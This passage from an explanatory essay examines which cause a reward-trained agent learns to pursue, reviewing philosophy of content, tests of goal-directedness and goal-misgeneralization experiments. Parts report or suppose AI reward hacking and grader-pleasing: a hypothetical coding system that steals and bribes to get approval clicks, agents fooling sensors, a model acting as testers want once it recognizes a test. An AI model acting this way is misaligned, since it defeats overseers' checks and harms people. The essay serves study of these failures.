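| The cause given which the belief is most probable | Yes | No |
| The cause whose probability the belief raises most | Yes | No |
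| The cause that raises the belief's probability most | Yes | No |

A theory gets a "yes" if it gives the right answer on at least one set of probabilities that fits the problem. This is a weak requirement, and a "no" means that the theory fails on every such set.

An invented series of 100 trials in the strawberry room, with the button press replacing the belief, shows why the results split this way. A strawberry is on the pedestal in 90 trials. The person is often distracted, so she judges that one is there in only 60 of those trials, and never in the ten trials without one. She presses the button all 60 times. In the remaining 40 trials, she presses it by accident eight times, six of them when a strawberry is there.

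| Candidate | How probable it is, given a press | How probable a press is, given the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Strawberry on pedestal | 66/68 = 97% | 66/90 = 73% |
| Person judges it one | 60/68 = 88% | 60/60 = 100% |

In the right-hand column, the judgement must score highest, for the same reason that later links had the higher contrast. In the middle column, the strawberry can score highest, but only because strawberries are so common in this room that one is usually there even when she presses by accident. The same reasoning favours the purchase at least as much, since every strawberry on the pedestal was bought first. In Roche and Sober's example, the earliest cause is not a precondition of the middle one, so the middle one can score highest, at 67.6% against 63.7% for the earlier cause and 63.2% for the later.

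Disjunctions reverse the advantage. Adding "or a replica" to a description can't make it less probable given a press, and makes it more probable if the person ever presses for a replica. The rule that selects the most probable cause then prefers the disjunction. But the probability of a press given "a strawberry or a replica" is an average of the rates for strawberries and for replicas, so "strawberry" scores higher on that measure as long as the person presses less often for replicas than for strawberries.

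Roche and Sober combine the rules into 240 hybrids, none of which handles both problems. Of these, 120 require a cause to meet several of the conditions, so they exclude the right cause if any one of those conditions does. The other 120 require a cause to meet at least one condition, so they accept any wrong cause that one of their conditions would accept.

They then try three ways out. Treating each rule as only a necessary condition, or only a sufficient one, fails. So does replacing the measures with the standard statistical measures of correlation or mutual information. What shows some promise is a different measure of how strongly a belief B supports a candidate X:

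Pr(X | B)² − Pr(X)²

A theory that selects the candidate with the highest score can handle both problems. Roche and Sober admit that the measure is strange, since nothing explains why the probabilities should be squared rather than cubed. It also fails a slightly harder disjunction problem, in which dogs and foxes each raise the probability of the belief. They treat the measure as a reason to keep looking for the right theory rather than as the theory itself.

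A referee for Roche and Sober suggested something close to Dretske's idea. If a dog causes the belief by several routes, through different retinal states on different occasions, then the dog is more probable given the belief than any one of those states is. Roche and Sober reply that the dog may be no more probable than the disjunction of all the retinal states (that at least one of them occurred).

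Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, give another reason to think that content depends on more than probabilities. Some harmless droneflies look like bees, and predators avoid both. Suppose 40% of the insects a predator meets are bees and 60% are droneflies, and each sets off its alarm equally often. Droneflies then cause most of the alarms, but it would be odd to say that the alarm means "dronefly" when the predator avoids droneflies because bees sting. If content depended on these frequencies, we could change what an animal's brain state means by killing some bees. Similarly, an agent could change what the button stands for by making enough replicas. Artiga and Sebastián suggest adding function to the account, though they suspect that function would then provide most of the explanation.

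### Reward as evidence

Dretske was writing about animals, but his idea has a counterpart in reinforcement learning. If several independent routes lead from strawberries to reward, the agent has a reason to treat strawberries, rather than any one route, as the goal.

This assumes that reward can be evidence about something else. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) defends that assumption for natural agents with an analogy to sight. A retinal signal updates our estimate of an object's distance, but the estimate is about the distance, not the signal. De Font-Reaulx argues that a reward signal similarly updates the mind's estimate of a hidden quantity, "basic value", and that the mind tries to maximize this quantity. Someone who stimulates their own reward signal produces misleading evidence, and can discount it as they would a known optical illusion.

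Under simplifying assumptions, even ordinary reward learning converges on the hidden quantity if the signal is right on average in each situation. It doesn't do so if the signal is systematically misleading, for example if healthy eating matters but the signal responds to sugar. Random slips by the person in the strawberry room might average out, but if she approves of every good replica, more training won't correct the error. The theory also doesn't specify what the hidden quantity is. An agent could treat the button as evidence of the person's judgement as easily as evidence of a strawberry.

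The analogy with sight is also limited because the toad's cells respond to the retinal image, whereas in many artificial learners, as Turner stressed, reward only strengthens the processing that came before it. Butlin points out in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* that reward therefore makes no difference to how a simple network, trained without a model of its environment, processes the input that earned it. Other systems take earlier rewards as input and can link them to what they observed and did. Several routes can serve as evidence for these systems, or for one that reasons explicitly about its training, but in the simpler network they can only affect which behaviour training strengthens.

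### Two sensors

Suppose the trainers replace the person with a camera that detects the look of a strawberry and a sensor that detects its smell. They could give a reward when either responds, or only when both do.

| On the pedestal | Camera | Smell sensor | Reward if either is enough | Reward if both must respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry in the open | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Strawberry in the dark | no | yes | yes | no |
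| Strawberry under glass | yes | no | yes | no |
| Plastic strawberry | yes | no | yes | no |
| Scented candle | no | yes | yes | no |
| Scented plastic strawberry | yes | yes | yes | yes |

If a detection by either sensor is enough to earn the reward, we have Dretske's arrangement. A strawberry in the dark earns a reward without the camera, which counts against a goal about the camera, and a strawberry under glass earns one without the smell sensor, which counts against a goal about that sensor. A goal about strawberries fits both cases. Suppose half the trials take place in the dark and half under glass, a strawberry is present in half of each, and the unblocked sensor is wrong 5% of the time. The strawberry then predicts the reward with 95% accuracy, while either sensor alone predicts it with 75% accuracy, because a blocked sensor is no better than a guess.

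Adding a second route therefore reverses the earlier result that the later link always predicts better, but only for links on a single route. "One of the sensors responded" still predicts the reward with 100% accuracy. For a learner that can read both sensors, it saves about 0.29 bits per label over "strawberry", which overcomes a 100-bit handicap in about 350 labels.

The version that requires both sensors resembles Squint, a device Dan Lloyd designed to illustrate his theory of representation (described in Aizawa, 1994, *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*). Squint has two light sensors with overlapping fields of view and moves forward only when both fire. Each sensor sometimes fires with no light present, but both rarely do so at once. If each misfired independently 5% of the time, both would misfire together only 0.25% of the time. Lloyd holds that the signal represents the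 single natural event most likely to have set off both sensors, which is a light where their fields overlap rather than two lights, one in each outer area. Aizawa objects that Lloyd's conditions are too weak and assign implausible contents.

If the strawberry agent is rewarded only when both sensors respond, fakes become useful in training. The plastic strawberry and the candle earn no reward, so they count against goals about the camera and the smell sensor respectively. But the strawberry in the dark also earns no reward, which counts against the intended goal. So when both sensors must respond, trainers should include fakes that fool one sensor and make sure that both sensors can detect every real strawberry. If either sensor is enough, they should leave out fakes and vary how real strawberries reach the sensors.

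Balthazar's point about unvarying conditions applies to both versions. If every training strawberry sits uncovered in good light and nothing else sets off a sensor, the two sensors always respond together, and the second adds no information. Lloyd's assumption that one event is more likely than a coincidence also fails if someone arranges the coincidence. For example, an agent that can scent a plastic strawberry can easily fool both sensors at once.

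Trainers could imitate Dretske's open-ended learning by adding a weighing scale, then a taste test, and so on. Each addition would rule out a goal defined by the earlier list of sensors, but not the goal "strawberry". This is a better defence than any fixed pair of sensors, as long as the new sensors detect strawberries in different ways, since two cameras would both register the same replica as a strawberry.

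### Where the routes meet

All the sensors lead to one reward signal, however many there are. The description "the reward arrives" therefore still holds when more sensors are added, and it predicts the reward perfectly by definition.

Dretske didn't face this difficulty in the same form because the rat's routes meet in the state whose content is in question. Roche and Sober exclude a belief from the candidates for its own content, since a belief can't cause itself. In reinforcement learning, the routes usually meet one link earlier, in a number outside the agent, and that number is still a candidate. If the trainers kept the sensors' signals separate and let each adjust the agent directly, the routes would meet in the adjustment of the agent's weights, and an agent that understood its training could make that adjustment its goal instead.

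If function picks out the worm for the toad, perhaps an agent's training history can pick out the strawberry. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, offers the most developed account of how training gives a system goals. He compares a reinforcement learner with AlexNet, a network trained on labelled photographs. AlexNet learns the correct output for each image, and its outputs don't affect which image comes next. Training gives its parts functions but doesn't give the whole system a goal. A reinforcement learner's actions do change what happens next, and training preserves an action because it contributes to reward over a whole series of steps. Butlin thinks these features make the system an agent with goals.

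Q-learning, one of Butlin's examples, shows how an early action can earn credit for a later reward. The system estimates the value of each action in each situation and, after acting, corrects the estimate in the direction of

reward + γ × (value of the best next action) − (current estimate),

where γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the only reward, 1, comes when the agent puts a strawberry on the pedestal. Placing the strawberry comes to have a value of 1, carrying it to the pedestal 0.9 and buying it 0.81. Buying never earns anything directly, but the agent learns to do it because of where it leads.

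On Butlin's account, an agent's actions succeed to the extent that they contribute to reward, so the robot succeeds when it presses the button. Butlin means that the agent's history makes reward the standard for judging its actions, not that the agent has reward in mind. The online essay *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states an agent pursues from the measure by which it values them. Reward is the measure on Butlin's account, but the state the agent pursues could still be a strawberry on the pedestal.

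Training history doesn't settle which state that is, for the same reason that Neander's theory needed supplementing. Training preserved the agent's actions both because they put strawberries on the pedestal and because doing so got the button pressed. If selecting a system for one thing by way of another selects it for both, then training selected the agent for both. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that systems which use a model of their environment to search ahead can act for reasons. In such a system, we can also check whether the model associates reward with strawberries or with button presses. But if the two always went together in training, the model could have learned either association.

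Evolution preserved the toad's visual system because toads that caught worms had more offspring, yet nobody concludes that the T5(2) cells represent offspring. Something can therefore determine what a selection process keeps without being what the resulting states represent. Reward is like offspring in that it follows the agent's actions and determines which of them persist, so it need not be what the agent pursues. But if the agent receives the reward and learns from it what to pursue, reward is also like the retinal image, and the argument from several routes doesn't rule it out. Both may be true of the same system, so finding out what it pursues requires behavioural tests that separate the strawberry, the sensors and the reward.

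## Testing which cause an agent pursues

To find out which link in a causal chain an agent is working for, we can interfere with the chain and watch whether the agent keeps working. We can guarantee a link, so that it happens whatever the agent does, or break the connection leading to it, so that nothing the agent does can bring it about. In both cases an agent that cares only about that link or later ones has nothing left to work for, while an agent whose target comes earlier still does.

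### Goals and habits in animals

Psychologists use such tests to distinguish goals from habits. A rat may press a lever because it wants the food, or because the lever has come to trigger the press. Experimenters make the food less attractive (a procedure called devaluation) by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with a drug that makes it ill, and then count its presses. A rat that was pressing for the food presses less, while a rat pressing out of habit continues. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, stresses that the lever delivers nothing during the test. Otherwise the unpleasant food could discourage the habit.

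Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, ran this test on 27 mice. Each mouse learned to press a lever for drops of a chocolate or vanilla drink. In the last stage of training, a press earned a drop only after an interval that averaged 30 seconds. One group had two days of this stage and the other had seven. Each mouse then took two ten-minute tests with a lever that delivered nothing. Before one test it had unlimited access to the flavour it had worked for, and before the other, to the alternative flavour. The alternative was a control, because a full mouse might press less whichever flavour it had drunk. The mice with two days of the last stage pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for, but the mice with seven days pressed about equally often in both tests.

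In a further test, a drop arrived every 20 seconds without a press, and each press restarted the wait. The briefly trained mice pressed less, while the heavily trained mice kept pressing and got fewer drops. When the researchers suppressed activity in a brain region called the dorsolateral striatum, the heavily trained mice adjusted to both changes again, so their practice had not erased what they knew about the drink.

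Practice doesn't always produce a habit. In experiments that Bouton reviews, a tone signalled when rats could earn food by pressing a lever. Rats that earned food during every tone formed a habit, but rats that earned it during only half of the tones were still pressing to get the food after about 1,054 rewarded presses.

Continued pressing doesn't always indicate a habit either. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) describes rats that had only ever eaten a certain food when hungry. After a full meal, they kept pressing for it as often as hungry rats did. They stopped only after they had tried the food on a full stomach and learned that it was worth less to them in that state. A devaluation test therefore works only if the agent knows that the outcome has lost its value.

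An animal can also come to want an earlier link for its own sake. In an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues that Rigoli recounts, rats learned that a visual cue preceded sugar water. The researchers then paired the sugar water with a drug that made the rats sick. The rats still pressed a lever whose only effect was to show them the cue.

### The tests on the strawberry chain

Suppose that a colleague carries any berry the agent buys to the pedestal, so that the agent's only job is to buy one. Buying takes some effort, and the agent knows about each change before it acts. Whether it still buys a berry depends on its target:

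| Change to the room | Target: berry bought | Target: strawberry on pedestal | Target: person sees one | Target: person judges it one | Target: button pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colleague is away, or will put out a berry from the garden anyway | buys | stops | stops | stops | stops |
| A cloth hides the pedestal, or a screen shows her a strawberry anyway | buys | buys | stops | stops | stops |
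| She is sure that any berry today is wax, or sure that it is real | buys | buys | buys | stops | stops |
| The button is stuck up, or stuck down | buys | buys | buys | buys | stops |

Each row of the table contains one change that blocks a link and one that guarantees it, and both changes give the same result. Of the targets in the table, only the strawberry leads an agent to stop buying when the colleague is away but keep buying when a cloth hides the pedestal.

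An agent that buys out of habit would buy in every row, just like an agent whose goal is the purchase. We could tell them apart by guaranteeing the purchase with a standing order at the shop. Only the agent with the goal would then stop buying.

### A definition of intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses the idea of guaranteeing an outcome to define intention. An agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to produce that outcome too. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he wouldn't start the fire if he were going to get it anyway. The loss of the car is a foreseen side effect, since he would still start the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed regardless.

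Formally, let π be the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), π′ an alternative policy, and Y a set of outcomes. The agent intends the outcomes in Y if, for some π′,

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ when Y is held at the values it has under π,

and no smaller set of outcomes would satisfy this. The second condition keeps irrelevant outcomes out of Y. A similar condition limits the circumstances in which the outcomes are held fixed, so that an agent doesn't count as intending a lucky result that would have happened anyway.

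Suppose the strawberry agent values a button press at 10 and pays 1 to buy a berry, which leaves it with 9. If the press is guaranteed, doing nothing gives it 10, so it intends the press. If a strawberry on the pedestal is guaranteed, the person sees it and presses the button. Doing nothing again gives 10, so the agent intends the strawberry too. If only the juice stain is guaranteed, doing nothing gives 0, so the stain is a side effect.

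The definition deliberately counts means as intended, so a robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans. The definition doesn't separate ends from means by itself, but on a single causal chain with one end, the end is the latest link that the agent intends. If the agent valued the strawberry at 10 and the press at nothing, it would still get 0 for doing nothing even if the press were guaranteed, so it would not intend the press.

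Agents can also act for several reasons at once, as when someone gives to charity both to help people and to look good. Ward and colleagues allow for this by guaranteeing several outcomes together. Mixed goals make the simpler tests in the table harder to interpret. Suppose an agent values a strawberry on the pedestal at 5 and a button press at 5. When the button is stuck, the agent keeps buying strawberries at a price of 1, like an agent that cares only about the strawberry, but stops at a price of 6, like an agent that cares only about the button. Repeating the tests at several prices would reveal the mixture.

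Since we usually don't know a system's utilities, Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version that depends only on whether the system changes its policy when the outcomes are fixed. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that responds optimally to every intervention and switches policies only for a strict gain. They tried the behavioural version on GPT-4 by adding a guaranteed outcome to the conversation.

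| Situation | Guaranteed outcome | GPT-4's response | Did it intend the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user fears a heart attack and asks about taking aspirin | An ambulance is on its way | Stops urging the user to call for help and recommends aspirin | Yes |
| GPT-4 has to make the user say "banana" | The user says "banana" | Stops hinting | Yes |
| The same | The user says "apple" | Keeps hinting | No |
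| The user will say "banana" only after "monkey" | The user says "monkey" | Moves on to "banana" | Yes, as a means |

Each demonstration is a single conversation, so they don't show how reliably the model behaves this way. Another case shows how the method can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this change means GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, or that the mention may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The added sentence guaranteed that the user would know how to make C-4 and also named the explosive, so it changed two things at once. A control prompt in which the user named C-4 without claiming to know how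 to make it would separate the two effects.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a score. Their "maximum-entropy goal-directedness" measures how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. A skilled agent and a clumsy one will pursue the same goal differently. So for each level of success, they construct a policy that achieves that level but is otherwise as random as possible, and they use whichever of these policies fits the agent best. For each decision, the score is the average of

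log(probability the best-fitting policy gives to the agent's action) − log(1 / number of available actions).

For example, suppose a mouse can see whether cheese is to its left or right, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The first term averages −0.50 and the second is −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19 for the cheese. If it always moved towards the cheese, it would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. To score a variable without knowing exactly what the agent wants from it, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over all ways of assigning utilities to the variable's values.

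Now suppose the strawberry agent chooses whether to put a strawberry on the pedestal, and the room is dark half the time. The person presses the button whenever she sees a strawberry, but she can't see one in the dark.

| Agent's behaviour | Score for the strawberry | Score for the button |
|---|---|---|
| Always places a strawberry | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Always places one in the light, and half the time in the dark | 0.13 | 0.35 |

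A goal about the button predicts what the agent does in the light, but in the dark it gives the agent no reason to prefer either action. The strawberry therefore scores higher in the first row, and the button scores higher in the second.

Without the dark trials, the two targets would tie. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an earlier link screens off a later one from the agent's actions, the earlier link scores at least as high, because any goal about the later link can be rewritten as a goal about the earlier one that produces the same behavior. If a strawberry raises the probability of a press from 6% to 93%, an agent that values a press at 1 behaves like one that values a strawberry at 0.93 and an empty pedestal at 0.06. In the example above, the light affects both the agent's choice and the press, so the strawberry alone doesn't screen off the press.

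The bias here is toward earlier links in the causal chain, whereas later links do at least as well at predicting labels. MacDermott and colleagues point out that in the extreme case, any agent that acts deterministically gets the maximum score for its own actions. So someone has to decide in advance which variables are worth scoring.

The score can also be higher for a goal that is too specific. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues took policies that were optimal for reaching a rewarded region on a grid and widened the region from one square to four. The score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, but the best score they found for any goal stayed between about 32 and 35. The policies headed for the nearest rewarded squares, so a goal limited to those squares predicted their behaviour better than the actual reward did. Similarly, an agent that wants any strawberry but always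 uses the nearest shop would appear to want that shop's strawberries.

### Finding what an agent values for its own sake

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use interventions to infer which variables are decisions and which are the ends those decisions serve. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Their procedure counts a variable as an end if two conditions hold:

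- The agent still adapts to changes in how the variable comes about after the experimenter has cut the variable's effects on everything later.
- The agent stops adapting if its own decision no longer affects anything.

In one example, a mouse stands on ice in the middle of three squares. It goes where it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse should choose right. If the ice changed so that the mouse usually slipped, it should choose left. The mouse therefore adapts to how its choice affects its position. But if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would have no reason to adapt to the ice. Its goal is therefore to get the cheese, and its position matters only as a means to that goal.

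The two methods give different results for this mouse. The mouse's position screens off getting the cheese from its choice, so MacDermott and colleagues' theorem implies that position must score at least as high as the cheese. In the strawberry room, Kenton and colleagues' procedure would cut the strawberry's effects on the person and the button, tell the agent about this change, and then move the berries to another shop. If the agent went to the new shop, that would show that it values the strawberry for its own sake.

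The methods also give different results for systems that have stopped learning. Kenton and colleagues note that an ordinary thermostat wouldn't adapt if its heater began to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. They therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Likewise, they count the training process of most reinforcement learners as an agent, but not the fixed policy it produces.

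This could give a misleading answer in the strawberry room. If we retrained the agent after each change, its behaviour would follow the button, because the button determines what training strengthens. The procedure would identify the button as the end, even if the original agent pursued strawberries. We can compute a goal-directedness score for the original policy without retraining it. A language model may not need retraining either, since it can adapt to a change described in its prompt.

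MacDermott and colleagues also object that the procedure depends on which variables someone labels "mechanisms", the variables that describe how other variables work. Changing the labels can change whether the same causal model contains an agent. But they acknowledge that their own score reflects only the situations where they observe the agent, and suggest that scoring it under interventions might help.

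### What behaviour leaves open

None of these tests can distinguish targets that always occur together in the test. A stuck button separates the person's judgement from the press, but not the press from the number it produces in the computer's memory. Amin and Singh (2016) showed that an experimenter who can design new environments can, in principle, identify an agent's goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that this requires an agent that observes everything, acts optimally and generalizes perfectly. They doubt that agents built from language models meet these conditions.

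Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, question how precisely we can identify an agent's goal. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Even if we swapped the cheese for another piece, we would not know whether the mouse wanted all of it or only the protein. They conclude that goal-directedness isn't objectively measurable, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. Their examples show that no short list of tests settles every detail of a goal. But we can observe whether the agent stops buying berries when a cloth hides the pedestal, and the result rules out some targets whichever model we prefer.

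An intervention can also put the agent in a situation unlike its training. An agent that has never seen a covered pedestal might stop buying because it is confused, not because it has lost its reason to buy. We could let it get used to the cloth first, but if the button still gave feedback, those sessions would train the agent too. An agent that recognizes a test may also behave as the testers want for its own reasons.

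A goal can predict an agent's behaviour even if the agent doesn't represent it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who attributes goals wherever doing so helps to predict behaviour. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) instead treats goals as representations that combine with knowledge of the world to guide behaviour. An agent with a separate habit for every familiar room could score highly for strawberries without having a goal in this sense. If it were told that the shop had moved, its habits would still take it to the old address.

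### Looking inside a model

Arghal and colleagues examined both the behaviour and the internal states of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. They gave it text maps of mazes and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. They also trained probes, which are small classifiers, on the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and plans several moves ahead. The model's moves were broadly consistent with what the probes found. Probes can help to distinguish a wrong goal from a wrong belief, since a model that heads for the wrong square because it believes the goal is there is still pursuing the goal.

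They also tested whether the model would pursue something that is usually only a means. In some mazes it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it always fetched the key. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. Of its non-optimal moves, 75% were towards the key, although such moves made up less than 3% of the total. When two paths to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. This resembles how the rats kept working for the cue, but the prompt had explained what keys and doors do, so the model may have assumed that it would need the key.

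Finding the goal's location inside a model doesn't show that the model values reaching it. In the strawberry room, an agent that wants the button pressed also has to keep track of the strawberry, so a probe could find the strawberry's position whichever is the target. Changing a representation is more informative than reading it, as when Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's representation of the grader and the model's behaviour changed. If we could make the strawberry agent represent the button as already pressed, without changing its beliefs about the strawberry, we could see whether it stopped buying berries. This would apply the stuck-button test to the agent's beliefs.

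## Goal misgeneralization: three ways to learn the wrong cause

Suppose the strawberry agent's pedestal stands next to the window throughout training. Someone then moves the pedestal across the room, and the agent carries a strawberry to the window and leaves it on the sill. This is goal misgeneralization, because the agent can still find, lift and carry strawberries but uses those skills for something its trainers never wanted.

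*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in neural networks trained by reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) added examples from other kinds of learning. Researchers designed many of these experiments to produce the failure, so the results show that it can happen but not how often.

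An agent can mistake three kinds of things for the intended goal. It may pursue something that merely accompanied success, like the window. It may pursue an earlier link in the causal chain that is only a means to the goal, as when it hoards berries. Or it may pursue a later link, such as the person's approval.

### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as follows. An agent trained on a reward R misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little of R in a new environment because it capably pursues some other reward R′. To decide whether an agent is pursuing anything, they compare two probabilities of its path τ. The first, p_agt(τ), is averaged over agents with various goals. The second, p_dev(τ), is averaged over "devices", which react to what is in front of them by fixed rules. The agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little of R and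 p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ) on average.

They checked this on paths they generated in a small grid. Some paths led reliably to the place where the goal used to be, and the method gave these a probability above 99.9% of coming from an agent. Other paths wandered at random until they met a memorized route, and these got about 7%.

Shah and colleagues drop the requirement that the system learn from reward. They add that it must still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little retraining or a better prompt would get it to do the task. They don't require the system to represent a goal internally.

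One of their examples shows how goal misgeneralization differs from a loss of competence. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, and in training it often had a partner that visited them in the correct order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it navigated the obstacles skilfully but followed the partner and was penalized repeatedly. It did far worse than an agent acting at random, even though it could observe its own rewards.

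A faulty reward is also a different problem, because an agent that exploits one behaves badly but still scores well. The partner-following agent's reward was correct throughout, yet the agent scored badly on it after training.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that neither definition specifies how low the reward has to be. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) require the agent to be "very suboptimal" compared with the best possible policy, but they don't set a number either.

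### Coins, corners and colours

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. Nothing else earns points. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, where it had been during training.

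The agent didn't ignore the coin completely, since it missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. In Shah and colleagues' replication, however, which used a different training algorithm, making the coin invisible hardly changed the score.

A further test showed that "it wants to reach the end" was too simple a description of the agent. The agent had two parts, a critic that estimated future reward and an actor that chose the moves. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall. So the actor had learned to move right rather than to reach the place the critic had learned to value. Moving right was also how the agent had previously reached the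 coin, so we could equally describe the actor as pursuing what had been a means to the coin.

In a maze experiment, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. In a second maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random position, so the agent could not rely on location. In the test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red line, and the agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

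This last result concerns grain, not position. "Something yellow" and "a line" are both broader descriptions of the yellow line, but neither is a broader version of the other. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that whether the agent made a mistake depends on whether its trainers wanted lines. A follow-up, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), reproduced the preference for yellow and found that changing only the random seed used in training could reverse it. The preference depended on which of the image's red, green and blue channels the agent happened to use to detect its target.

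We couldn't have predicted these outcomes by applying difference-making to the training levels alone. In CoinRun's training levels, the agent got the reward exactly when it touched the coin, which was also exactly when it reached the end. Touching the coin and reaching the end therefore both satisfy List and Menzies's two conditionals across those levels, and both have a contrast of 1. If we count levels with the coin elsewhere as relevantly similar, only touching the coin satisfies the conditionals, but the agent had never seen such a level. Yablo's test has the same problem with the yellow line, because it depends on whether a yellow gem would have earned the reward, and there were no gems in training.

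When the evidence fits more than one goal equally well, as it does here, the learner's own biases determine which one it learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to prefer substitutes that are simpler to detect or more common than the real goal. The random seed result suggests that the bias can also be nearly accidental.

Such a tie can also arise without neural networks. In an example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant infers Alice's taste in flights from two past bookings. Both times she took a non-stop night flight, and every alternative had a stop. Her strong dislike of stops explains both choices, so the assistant can learn little from them about what she thinks of price or night flights. It chooses weights that fit the bookings perfectly but imply that she likes expensive night flights, and then books her the worst flight available.

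### Means pursued for their own sake

In three other experiments, the learned target did contribute to success. Langosco and colleagues ran the experiment with keys, and Shah and colleagues ran the other two.

| Task | Training | Change at test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect keys and use them to open chests; only opening a chest earns reward | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | The agent collected all the keys before opening the last chests |
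| Collect apples (+1) and avoid monsters (−1); a shield destroys a monster on contact | 25-step episodes, with monsters nearly always present | 200-step episodes, in which the agent often destroyed every monster | The agent kept collecting shields and got fewer apples than one trained on long episodes |
| Work out sums such as x + y − 3, asking the user for unknown values | Ten examples in the prompt, each with two unknowns | Sums with no unknowns | The language model Gopher asked redundant questions, such as "What's 6?" |

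The agent with the keys sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen.

Unlike reaching the end of the level, collecting keys does cause reward. If an agent collects k keys in a maze with c chests and opens every chest it can, its reward is the smaller of k and c. With 3 keys and 10 chests, each key adds a point, but with 10 keys and 3 chests, the last seven keys add nothing. The agent had learned a dependence of reward on keys that held in training but not at test.

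As Shah and colleagues stress, the training evidence here did distinguish the candidates. Picking up a key earned nothing until the agent opened a chest, so across moments of play, "opened a chest" correlates with reward more closely than "has a key". Likewise, no agent earned a point by picking up a shield. Difference-making applied to the training data would therefore have favoured the intended goal, but the learner still went wrong. An agent that overvalued keys lost almost no reward while keys were scarce, so training did little to correct it. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which did include periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

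Following the partner through the spheres was also a means. That case is more worrying in one respect, because nobody designed the training to produce it.

### The evaluator's reaction

The 2022 papers gave a hypothetical example, but no experiment, of a system learning a target later in the causal chain. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that writes changes to software, which people approve by clicking a "merge" button. In training, the best way to get clicks is to write useful code. But the system's goal is to get clicks, and once it understands its situation well enough, it steals money and bribes people to click.

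Friedl and colleagues have since given this worry a mathematical form. Suppose an agent learns to say whether pieces of code are correct, and an engineer grades its answers. The agent could learn to report whether the code is correct, or whether the engineer would think so. They prove two results about agents that respond optimally to every training situation:

- If the engineer makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every such agent reports the engineer's opinion, because only that earns full reward.
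- If the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, both kinds of agent earn full reward. A training method that is indifferent between them may produce either.

The first result is an exact version of Arbital's argument about the person who slips up while labelling strawberries. The second shows that perfect labels don't remove the risk, but not how large the risk is. Real training methods are also not indifferent, since they have the kinds of bias that decided between yellow and diagonal. The experiments on o3, in which the model increasingly followed what it believed its grader wanted, come closer to showing what real training does.

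Whether a goal at a later link counts as misgeneralization depends on what we call the reward. If the strawberry agent's reward is the button press, an agent that builds a robot to press the button still scores perfectly, and by Langosco and colleagues' standard the fault is in the reward. If the reward is a strawberry on the pedestal, which the button press happened to indicate correctly during training, the same agent, behaving the same way, has misgeneralized.

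### How much variation is enough

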